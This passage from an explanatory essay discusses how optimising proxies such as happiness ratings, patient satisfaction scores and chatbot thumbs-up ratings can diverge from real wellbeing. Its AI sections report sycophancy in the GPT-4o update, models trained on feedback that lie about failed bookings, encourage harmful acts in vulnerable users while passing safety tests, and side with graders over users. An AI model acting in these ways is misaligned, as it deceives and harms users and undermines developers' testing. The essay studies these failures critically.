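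Independence is a poor assumption about manipulation, though it may be a fair one about survey noise, such as the effect of a sunny afternoon on somebody's answer. The teatime sedative makes Ruth's life worse while also making her rating too high, and that combination does the most damage in these models.

A rating from 0 to 10 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because no answer can be wrong by more than 10 points. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe. But a system can still choose badly if most of the top-scoring schedules score well for the wrong reason. Suppose one possible daily schedule in a thousand scores above 9.5 because it sedates the residents, and one in a hundred thousand does so because it gives them wonderful days. A system that picks at random from the schedules above 9.5 will choose sedation about 99 times out of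 100.

Nobody has measured these tails for happiness ratings. The nearest evidence comes from reward models, AI models that learn to predict which answers people prefer. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small ones on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by another model. They also searched for word sequences that would score unusually high. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of the goal, and warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

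Kwa and colleagues also studied a common safeguard, which penalises a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by a statistical distance called KL divergence. The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. This greatly raises its average score while hardly changing the distance, so the penalty doesn't prevent it.

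El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that heavy tails are more likely when a system changes the people it serves. They simulated a user whose stated wishes drift towards whatever an algorithm has already recommended. The test for choosing an algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, delivered only 986 in use, while the best one available would have delivered 56,539. The simulation shows that picking the top scorer can give a very poor result even when the proxy correlates strongly with its target, but they do not regard it as compelling evidence about real platforms because it is very simple.

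*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Such a system can depart from what people want in any of the many directions its objective leaves open, so Maier and colleagues think it would take unusual luck for the errors to have a thin enough tail. Their argument is a reason for caution but not an established result, since the theorems cover only particular distributions and the few reward models that have been checked looked better than the argument would suggest. Their claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is better supported, because calculating it would require the true goal in mathematical form, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

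### A complete list with the wrong weights

Including everything people care about in a proxy does not guarantee a good outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that go up with every feature people care about but trade the features off at different rates from those people would choose. The frontier is the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling. If the possibilities are bounded, every state on the frontier, including the worst, can be reached by maximising some proxy of this kind.

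In one thought experiment, an AI system runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate figures for each. Depending on how it weighs them, it might still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve an enormous number of dreadful meals.

Moderate errors in the weights do little harm in Neth's world. An index that counts happiness twice as much as beauty leads the planner to choose happiness of about 3.74 and beauty of about 2.74, for a true value of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. The loss is small because each further gain in happiness means giving up more beauty, so the planner has good reason to keep some beauty. Beauty disappears completely only if the index counts happiness at least 19 times as much. For an index like the one Ruan and colleagues propose, this suggests that including everything important matters more than the exact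 weights, unless some weight is close to zero.

A complete proxy also gives some protection. Maximising it always leads to the frontier, so in Neth's world no complete proxy could take people to (0, 0), where they have neither happiness nor beauty. Cross and colleagues prove that a complete proxy can lead to the worst state only if the range of possibilities has a shape they call "not terribly natural".

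### When maximising is safe

Some proxies are safe to maximise however powerful the system is. Suppose that a proxy P never differs from true value U by more than d, in any state that the system could bring about. Let p be the state where the proxy is highest and b the state that is really best. Then

U(p) ≥ P(p) − d ≥ P(b) − d ≥ U(b) − 2d.

The first and last steps hold because P and U are never more than d apart, and the middle step holds because no state has a higher proxy score than p. If a rating is always within half a point of the truth, maximising it leaves people at most one point worse off than they could have been. So maximising an imperfect proxy does not always lead to ruin.

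The difficult part is "any state that the system could bring about". The evening rating might be accurate to within half a point on every ordinary evening so far and still be six points too high when Ruth is sedated. Cross and colleagues show that being right almost everywhere does little to make a proxy safe to maximise. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It agrees with its designers about the value of three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An agent that maximises this value will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world, however small a share of states a proxy is allowed to get wrong, some proxy stays within that limit and still leads to the worst outcome. It matches true value nearly everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state.

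This proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked example is not very natural and that they cannot say how likely training is to produce such a proxy. But searching for high scores makes the danger more realistic, because a system that finds a spike will select it, even if nobody would have come across it by chance.

Theorems about the long run also don't show how soon a proxy will fail. Neth accepts that maximising a proxy often helps for a while. A finance ministry that raises average life satisfaction by a tenth of a point over ten years may never get near the point where the measure stops tracking wellbeing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI training, describes the same pattern. Early in training, a higher proxy score goes with better quality, but the link breaks later, once the model has moved into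 unfamiliar territory.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why an imperfect goal is more dangerous in a more capable AI system. A system that managed an electricity grid's software would probably do little harm if it acted at random, because even getting a software change accepted takes skill. A highly capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do far more damage. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, because preventing it would take more information than designers could practically supply. They also prove that limiting the system's abilities by the right amount leads to good results with the same imperfect goal. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their goals were harmless.

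The risk of failure therefore depends on how hard somebody is optimising. If an index omits something important that people now have, and a capable system maximises the index without limit, we should expect wellbeing to fall. Wellbeing could also fall when officials use the index to choose between a few familiar policies, but it is more likely to improve. Cross and colleagues recommend looking into quantilisers, which pick at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the one with the highest score. This keeps some of the benefits of optimisation with less risk.

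### Changing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider whether people could, in principle, forbid the robot to affect any feature that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The planner could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra value that a small amount of resources would produce if used on that feature. In Neth's world at (4, 2), a unit of resources produces four times as much value when used on beauty as on happiness. The planner should therefore switch the proxy to beauty until resources would produce more value if used on happiness. By switching back and forth in small steps, the planner can approach the best state at (3.32, 3.32) without using a complete proxy.

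This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to react, lets them change its goal, and never destroys an omitted feature without gaining anything by it. Without the last assumption, the safest course is to switch the robot off at once, since it might ruin beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone could stop it. Neth objects, more basically, that to know which feature is most sensitive, the planner must be able to measure all of them and their effect on true value, and a planner who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

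Less ambitious versions are still useful. The care home's owners could add walking speed to their index once they saw residents losing their strength, although the residents would already have suffered some harm. Tracking several proxies also helps, but Neth notes that it doesn't if they all miss the same thing.

His own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to use the best proxy available, stop as soon as things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. The planner does not have to measure beauty or know how good things are, but must be able to tell whether they are getting better or worse. On the route in the table, a planner who could tell only this would stop soon after (3.58, 3), at a true value of about 6.58, which is very close to the best possible. On a worse route, true value might fall from the first step, and the planner would have to stop with a small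 loss.

Even telling whether the residents are better or worse off can be hard. If the home cancels physiotherapy in September, they may not get noticeably weaker until January, and by then the cause might be the new schedule or an outbreak of flu. The owners also can't rely on the residents' own answers if the system has been sedating them. Relatives and an outside doctor may notice a problem if the home lets them visit.

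Neth thinks stopping is a plausible remedy in public policy, where people can often see that a target is doing damage. But he adds that an institution may have legal or organisational reasons to keep pursuing a target after everyone knows it has failed.

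## What happened when institutions were judged on wellbeing scores

Neth's planner wants people to do well and lacks only a good measure, but a real government also wants to win the next election. If voters judge it by a wellbeing score, it has reason to keep the score high whether or not people are doing well, and little reason to announce that the score no longer tracks wellbeing.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer base their case against happiness targets on this point. They object to maximising the total of people's happiness ratings, although they consider the ratings a satisfactory approximation to how well individuals are doing and have supported calls for national statistics on the subject.

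### What a government wants

Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, write a government's aims as

G = G(H, P, I),

where H is the happiness of the population, P is the private benefit that politicians get from office and I is their party's ideological goals. The government also needs enough votes to stay in power. When re-election looks safe, ministers can pursue P and I at the expense of H. When it is in doubt they maximise votes, but votes and happiness can depend on different things, since voters may not hold a government responsible for everything it does to their lives. Ministers therefore maximise happiness only under very restrictive conditions.

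An official happiness index would not necessarily solve this problem. Voters could use it to punish a government that made people unhappy, but they would see only the index, which a government can raise without making people happier.

Frey and Stutzer raise another objection that would apply even if every minister were benevolent. Some people adapt to an injury much better than others, so should a court award them less after a car accident? People with expensive aspirations suffer more from income tax, so should they pay less of it? Frey and Stutzer argue that a society has to settle such questions by some other procedure before anyone can maximise wellbeing. A strict follower of Bentham could reply that maximising total happiness already settles them, though few voters would like all the answers.

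### Ways to raise the index

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, consider what a government that feared defeat might do. It could reduce unemployment, which does lasting damage to life satisfaction, or stop subsidising long commutes, which also make people unhappy. In that case the index would be working as its supporters hope. But the government could also

- use its influence over the media to improve the public mood;
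- ask about wellbeing before politics, since political questions lower the answers, or hold the survey on Valentine's Day;
- leave out prisoners, immigrants and the mentally ill, and include visitors;
- send reminders to contented people who have not replied, but not to people in areas of high unemployment, and then discard very low answers as not serious;
- adopt a new happiness index when the old one disappoints;
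- hand out a pill that makes people feel better; or
- delete unhappy answers and invent happy ones.

The pill, like Ruth's teatime sedative, would change how people feel, and the propaganda would too, to some extent. The other methods only distort the average, so an independent survey could expose most of them. Frey and Gallus suggest making the body that compiles the index as independent as a central bank. When they wrote, such bodies were usually close to the government, and some were attached to the prime minister's office.

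Citizens can distort the index too. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) give the example of a left-wing voter under a right-wing government, who has reason to report less happiness than she feels, while the government's supporters have reason to report more. Nobody can check their answers, so people who exaggerate face no penalty except perhaps a bad conscience. Frey and Gallus cannot predict which group would have the larger effect.

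Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines tax revenue being shared between regions partly according to their wellbeing. If unhappy regions received more, their inhabitants would have reason to understate their wellbeing. He knows of no way to ask about wellbeing that would make answering honestly the best strategy for respondents. He also expects some people to answer carelessly or defiantly if they feel officials are treating them as part of an engineering problem.

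The argument about citizens is weaker than the one about governments. One answer among many thousands hardly moves a national average, so a purely selfish respondent would gain almost nothing by lying. Some might still lie as a gesture, the way people cheer for a team. Strategic answers are more likely in a small group such as the care home, where a resident who presses 8 instead of 3 raises the average by an eighth of a point and is left alone that evening.

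### What governments have done

Frey and Gallus admit that there is "only scant literature" on how far governments manipulate their data. Their documented cases all concern economic statistics. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7 percent when, according to a press report they cite, the true figure was close to 24 percent. The European Commission found several instances of deliberate misreporting in Greece's deficit figures. Some governments have made unemployment look lower by no longer counting the long-term unemployed.

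Frey and Gallus infer that a happiness index would fare worse, because a single official goal attracts more pressure than one statistic among many, and because nobody can check an invented feeling against an observable price. This is sensible, but it isn't evidence of what governments have done to happiness scores. In one way, happiness scores are also easier to check, because anyone with a modest budget can ask a thousand people how satisfied they are, while recalculating a country's public debt is much harder.

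Several governments have adopted happiness as a goal, at least in words. Bhutan proclaimed in the 1970s that it wanted to maximise Gross National Happiness instead of national income. Frey and Gallus write that politicians in France, Britain, the United States and China have also taken up the idea. These declarations do not test the theory, which is about a government that voters judge by one number. British voters do not judge their government that way, so we could learn little from honest British figures about a country where an index decided elections.

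Even when nobody manipulates the figures, policymakers can choose which study to cite. Stutzer describes two analyses of a 1972 reform that kept British pupils in school for an extra year. One found that the reform raised their later life satisfaction and the other found that it lowered it, so a minister could cite a respectable study in defence of either policy.

Frey and Stutzer still want governments to measure happiness. They would have governments publish several indicators for each region, so that voters can compare authorities, and let parties and citizens argue about what to do. Like Thomas and Uminsky, Frey and Gallus expect several indicators to be harder to manipulate than one. Stutzer hopes that people will keep answering truthfully as long as their answers are one input among several and do not trigger decisions directly.

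Stutzer also argues that maximising an index ignores the value people place on having a say. In an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods produced much the same projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to consider it fair. This is good evidence for Stutzer's point. Asking people how satisfied they were also revealed something that a list of completed projects would have missed.

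### Satisfied patients and their death rate

American health care is a more direct test because some payments depend on patient ratings. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, gives hospitals a financial incentive to score well on the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS), a survey of discharged patients. Many health plans also use patient ratings to help set doctors' pay.

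*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about such ratings. It used a national household survey in which 51,946 adults reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The following year, the most satisfied quarter had 12 percent higher odds of hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8 percent more.

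For 36,428 of these people, Fenton and colleagues also had records of deaths over an average of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, income, illness and other factors, the most satisfied quarter had a 26 percent higher risk of dying at any given time than the least satisfied quarter (hazard ratio 1.26). The plausible range was 5 to 53 percent. The two middle quarters did not clearly differ in risk from the least satisfied.

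Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients ask for tests and drugs of little benefit, doctors agree in order to please them, and some of the treatment does harm. Good doctors also have to raise unwelcome subjects such as drug abuse. But the study was observational, and satisfied patients may have differed from dissatisfied ones in ways the adjustment missed. For example, seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and be more grateful to them. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) asked whether methodological problems of this kind had produced a spurious result. Fenton and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 when the analysis excluded people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their health as poor.

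Most of the same team studied the question again in a larger sample of 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within two years. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) found no link between satisfaction and death after adjusting only for social and demographic factors. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57 percent higher odds of dying. The link appeared in women but not in men, a difference nobody had predicted.

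Jerant and colleagues take this as evidence against hidden illness as the explanation, since adjusting for health revealed the link instead of removing it. But the link could also arise because some people give generous answers to every question. Such a person might call her health good when a gloomier patient in the same condition would call it fair. Comparing satisfied and dissatisfied patients who gave the same health answers may then mean comparing sicker people with healthier ones. Further adjustment for chronic diseases and hospital use did not weaken the link, which counts against this explanation, but a simple count of diseases is a poor measure of their severity. Neither study is enough to conclude that satisfying patients increases their risk of death.

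### Whether useless care earns better ratings

Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) directly tested one step of Fenton's explanation in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. They counted how often the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals received any of eight services that rarely help, such as prostate tests for men over 75 and early scans for ordinary back pain. Patients who value medicine highly may both seek more of it and rate it more generously. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of the care, the researchers took the ratings from a separate survey of almost entirely different patients of the same professionals.

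Researchers sorted health professionals into ten groups by how much useless care their patients received. On a 10-point scale, no two groups differed by more than 0.058 points in patients' ratings of overall care, their personal doctor or timely access. The only clear difference was in punctuality, which patients in the group with the most useless care rated 0.448 points lower than patients in the group with the least.

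A doctor who ordered pointless scans to win better ratings would therefore have gained nothing on average, but doctors may not know this. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for recent back pain. If both findings are right, a target can make care worse even when the worse care does not raise the score. The ratings might still fairly measure what patients think, in which case Goodhart's remark about collapsing statistics would not apply, but Campbell's worry about damage to the activity itself would.

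### Pain scores and opioids

Doctors' beliefs about the ratings also mattered in a dispute over the three HCAHPS questions about pain. The trial *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients* reproduces two of them: "how often was your pain well controlled?" and a question about how often staff had done everything they could to help. During the opioid epidemic, many clinicians reported feeling pressure to overprescribe because Medicare payments depended partly on the answers. The health department, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*, acknowledged the complaint but called the link to payment "very limited".

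In April 2016 the American Hospital Association urged Medicare to suspend the financial consequences of hospitals' pain scores, keep publishing the scores, and return redesigned questions to the payment scheme later (AHA, 2016). That November the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, removed pain from the payment formula. It said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel (CMS, 2016).

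The evidence from then and since is mixed but mostly reassuring. Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) examined 623,957 hospital stays of Medicare patients. On average, about 15 percent of stays led to a new opioid prescription within a week of discharge. The rate was slightly higher in hospitals where more patients said that staff had always managed their pain well. Hospitals at the 75th percentile on this measure had a rate 0.89 percentage points higher than those at the 25th. The difference could reflect pressure from the survey, but hospitals that treat pain well might prescribe more opioids even without a survey.

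A study of surgical patients in Michigan found no relationship between hospitals' opioid prescribing after operations and their pain scores, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Postoperative opioid prescribing and the pain scores* (2017). NEJM Journal Watch reports that the study covered 31,481 patients at 47 hospitals. The researchers concluded that hospitals in the state might be able to prescribe less without losing points or money, according to AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery*.

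Hospitals that prescribed less provide better evidence than these correlations. OR Manager reports that 43 Michigan hospitals followed new guidelines and within a year cut the average prescription after nine common operations from 26 pills to 18. Patients' ratings of their pain and satisfaction did not change, perhaps because they had been taking only about half of the pills. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) also found no change in satisfaction after a New York hospital group reduced its prescriptions, though only 25 of the 113 patients studied had surgery under the new policy.

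These studies show that hospitals probably did not need extra opioids to get good scores. But none of them compares prescribing before and after Medicare attached money to the survey, so they can't show how many doctors prescribed extra opioids because they believed it would help scores. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports the agency's concern that some hospitals were applying the scores to emergency departments, which the survey was not designed for. Many of its respondents were recovering from surgery.

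The agency replaced the old questions with new ones about whether staff had talked to patients about pain and its treatment. These gave hospitals less reason to eliminate pain by any means, but CMS later decided that even the new questions "could potentially impose pressure" to prescribe. A 2018 law to combat the epidemic required CMS to remove them. According to the survey's training material, HCAHPS (2019), patients discharged from October 2019 onward received a questionnaire with 29 items instead of 32, and no questions about pain.

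If the clinicians' fears were justified, the old questions failed because they didn't cover later harm from opioids. A patient who received too many might truthfully report that her pain was well controlled, then become addicted after she had filled in the form. The new questions were a sensible attempt to fix this. Dropping the subject altogether removed the incentive to overprescribe, but it also meant that the measure no longer covered pain. A hospital that neglects patients in pain to save staff time now loses fewer points for it, although some of those patients will presumably give it a lower overall rating.

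### Where ratings helped

The hospital scores also contain useful information. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes research by Thomas Tsai and colleagues on major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. In the month after surgery, Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with high satisfaction scores than at hospitals with low ones, largely because patients needed less care after discharge and fewer were readmitted. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a literature review, cites another study in which patients who were more satisfied with their care and discharge planning had a lower risk of readmission within 30 days.

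These are correlations, like Fenton's, and well-run hospitals may achieve both good ratings and good results. Still, they fit what one would expect patients to know. A patient can tell whether anybody explained how to look after her wound at home, and a misunderstanding about that can put her back in hospital. It is much harder for her to judge whether she needed a scan. Sanghavi and colleagues similarly found that the ratings in their study reflected long waits in the waiting room but not unnecessary tests.

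This suggests that ratings work best when they cover things the rater can observe and nobody treats a high score as proof that everything else is in order. Jerant and colleagues recommend weaker financial incentives, but would still use the scores to find clinicians with consistently low ratings, which may be signs of poor communication or burnout. Unlike a payment formula, this approach requires someone to talk to the clinician and find out what is wrong.

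## What happened when AI systems were trained on user satisfaction

A hospital has to wait for patients to go home and fill in a form before it gets their ratings. A chatbot company can collect ratings from millions of people seconds after each answer, and train the chatbot to give more of the answers they liked. If patients' ratings can diverge from how much they benefited, this kind of training could make users' ratings and benefit diverge much faster, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT.

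### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and that their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

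The new version went out on 24 and 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or helpfulness. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

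OpenAI attributes the flattery to several changes acting together. Besides adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither of its accounts describes a test that removes one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

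OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model thought that this one "felt" slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of measure that the training had just begun to reward. It went with the users' approval over its testers' unease, which it now calls "the wrong call".

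Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to what testers notice in conversation. It kept satisfaction as a goal. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This should help with advice that people soon regret, but it helps less when the advice changes what they want. A man who cut off his brother at a chatbot's suggestion may be quite satisfied a year later, and his rating would not include the effect on his brother.

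### Simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown under controlled conditions what training on user ratings can do. They started with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, and then repeated the process with the new version. They chose situations in which a user might reward the wrong thing:

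- A user asks for help with a booking. The booking system returns an error that the user cannot see, and admitting the error tends to earn a bad rating.
- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewards encouragement.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it at first and then give higher ratings.
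- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion, and rewards agreement.

The model learned to exploit these users within a few rounds. It claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. It encouraged people to take drugs, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with political views, however extreme.

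In real conversations, many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful behaviour a good rating, and the others rewarded sensible answers. Short descriptions portrayed the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their worst wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. In a home with forty residents, 2 percent is about one person, and an inspector who read only the other residents' conversations would find nothing wrong.

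The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, the harmful behaviour declined only a little, but the model did better on standard safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. The other was to have a second language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead talk customers out of their trips, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the damage. They showed no difference between the original model and one trained with users of whom 2 percent were gameable.

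Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but developers cannot rely on a system's talk of wellbeing as evidence that it promotes wellbeing.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers built in the users' flaws. It shows what training does if such users exist, and Williams and colleagues call the setup about harmful choices unrealistic. They did not run the experiment on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so it does not show whether real people give better ratings to answers that serve them worse. Training over longer conversations, where one might expect more manipulation, was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

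### What real people reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice on personal matters. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than the humans did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the user in 51 percent of 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the user was in the wrong. The forum can be mistaken, and because Cheng and colleagues chose only cases where it had blamed the user, the models could disagree with it only by being more lenient.

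Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed users or did not. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the model's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

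Some of these people may have been in the right and had nothing to apologise for. This is less likely in a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the narrator. The effects were larger there, at 62 and 28 percent. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. The research appeared in *Science* in March 2026 with three experiments and more than 2,400 participants, and The Next Web (2026) reports similar results.

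Hall and Hart compared agreeable and challenging chatbots in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. According to Lee's Korean-language account, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to come back. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

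Feeling that one has learned something is also a self-report, so this experiment does not compare a rating with a known benefit. But it shows that chatbots rank differently depending on whether people are asked if they would use them again or if they learned from them. Both questions are reasonable, so a company that trains on ratings has to decide which to ask, and a thumbs-up is probably closer to the first.

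People also like agreement when the subject is less personal. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) gave 1,000 people assistants with particular personalities and opinions. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy.

### How agreement gets into a model

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimises a chatbot against a reward model built from people's choices between pairs of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this process can make a chatbot more likely to agree with users. If people favour answers that accept a false premise, the reward model may learn to score agreement highly, and optimisation then strengthens the chatbot's tendency to agree. In tests on several models and datasets, the reward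 model's bias towards agreement predicted the direction in which the chatbot's behaviour would change, so a developer could in principle check for the problem before training.

Dropping the thumbs-up signal would not be enough to eliminate sycophancy, which also has other sources. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30 percent less accurate and 40 percent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. According to PsyPost's *training ai chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, the researchers modified five models by training them on 3,667 answers they had rewritten in a warmer style. This training did not require users to reward the models for agreeing. Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that long conversations, in which a chatbot stores details about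 the user, can also make it more agreeable.

A simple instruction may help a good deal. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling chatbots not to simply agree cut the answers that went along with delusions by 73.8 percent. But Hall and Hart's results suggest that many users would like such a chatbot less, which gives a company competing for their approval a reason to leave the instruction out.

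### Siding with the grader

The small model that Williams and colleagues trained learned particular tricks for winning good ratings. A more capable model might learn the general strategy of working out which answers the scoring process rewards and giving those. As long as that process rewards what users want, this model behaves just like one that serves users, so nobody can tell the two apart by watching them.

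Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore made the two disagree. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, had a language model write thousands of fake documents, such as style guides and news articles. These described a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In its simplest form, their measure is

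gap = A − B,

where A is the share of programs in a given style when the grader wants that style and users do not, and B is the share when users want it and the grader does not. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

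They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership rose during training, on average across 14 coding tests. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

In another test, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and had to break it to complete its task. This time the documents said that the grader rewarded either honesty or task completion, and always that OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

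| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promises more often than the early one when the documents said that honesty earned the reward, and far less often when they said the opposite.

These were unfinished versions without safety training, an automated process graded them, and the tests involved programming. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a model may attend to its grader in one setting and not in another. So the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots trained on satisfaction, where the user is the grader and what earns her thumbs-up can conflict with what she wants or needs. The results are more directly relevant to testing. If a model behaves well only where it expects a reward, a company may learn little from a wellbeing test about how the model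 treats people the rest of the time.

### Whether advice from a chatbot makes people better off

*Position*, a paper published in August 2026, calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on short-term approval. It describes conversations in which users were afraid of what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming a delusional interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary one. The paper proposes making wellbeing the target instead, just as Layard proposed replacing national income with wellbeing as a target. A developer would first have to find out how a chatbot affects people's wellbeing, which takes much longer than collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

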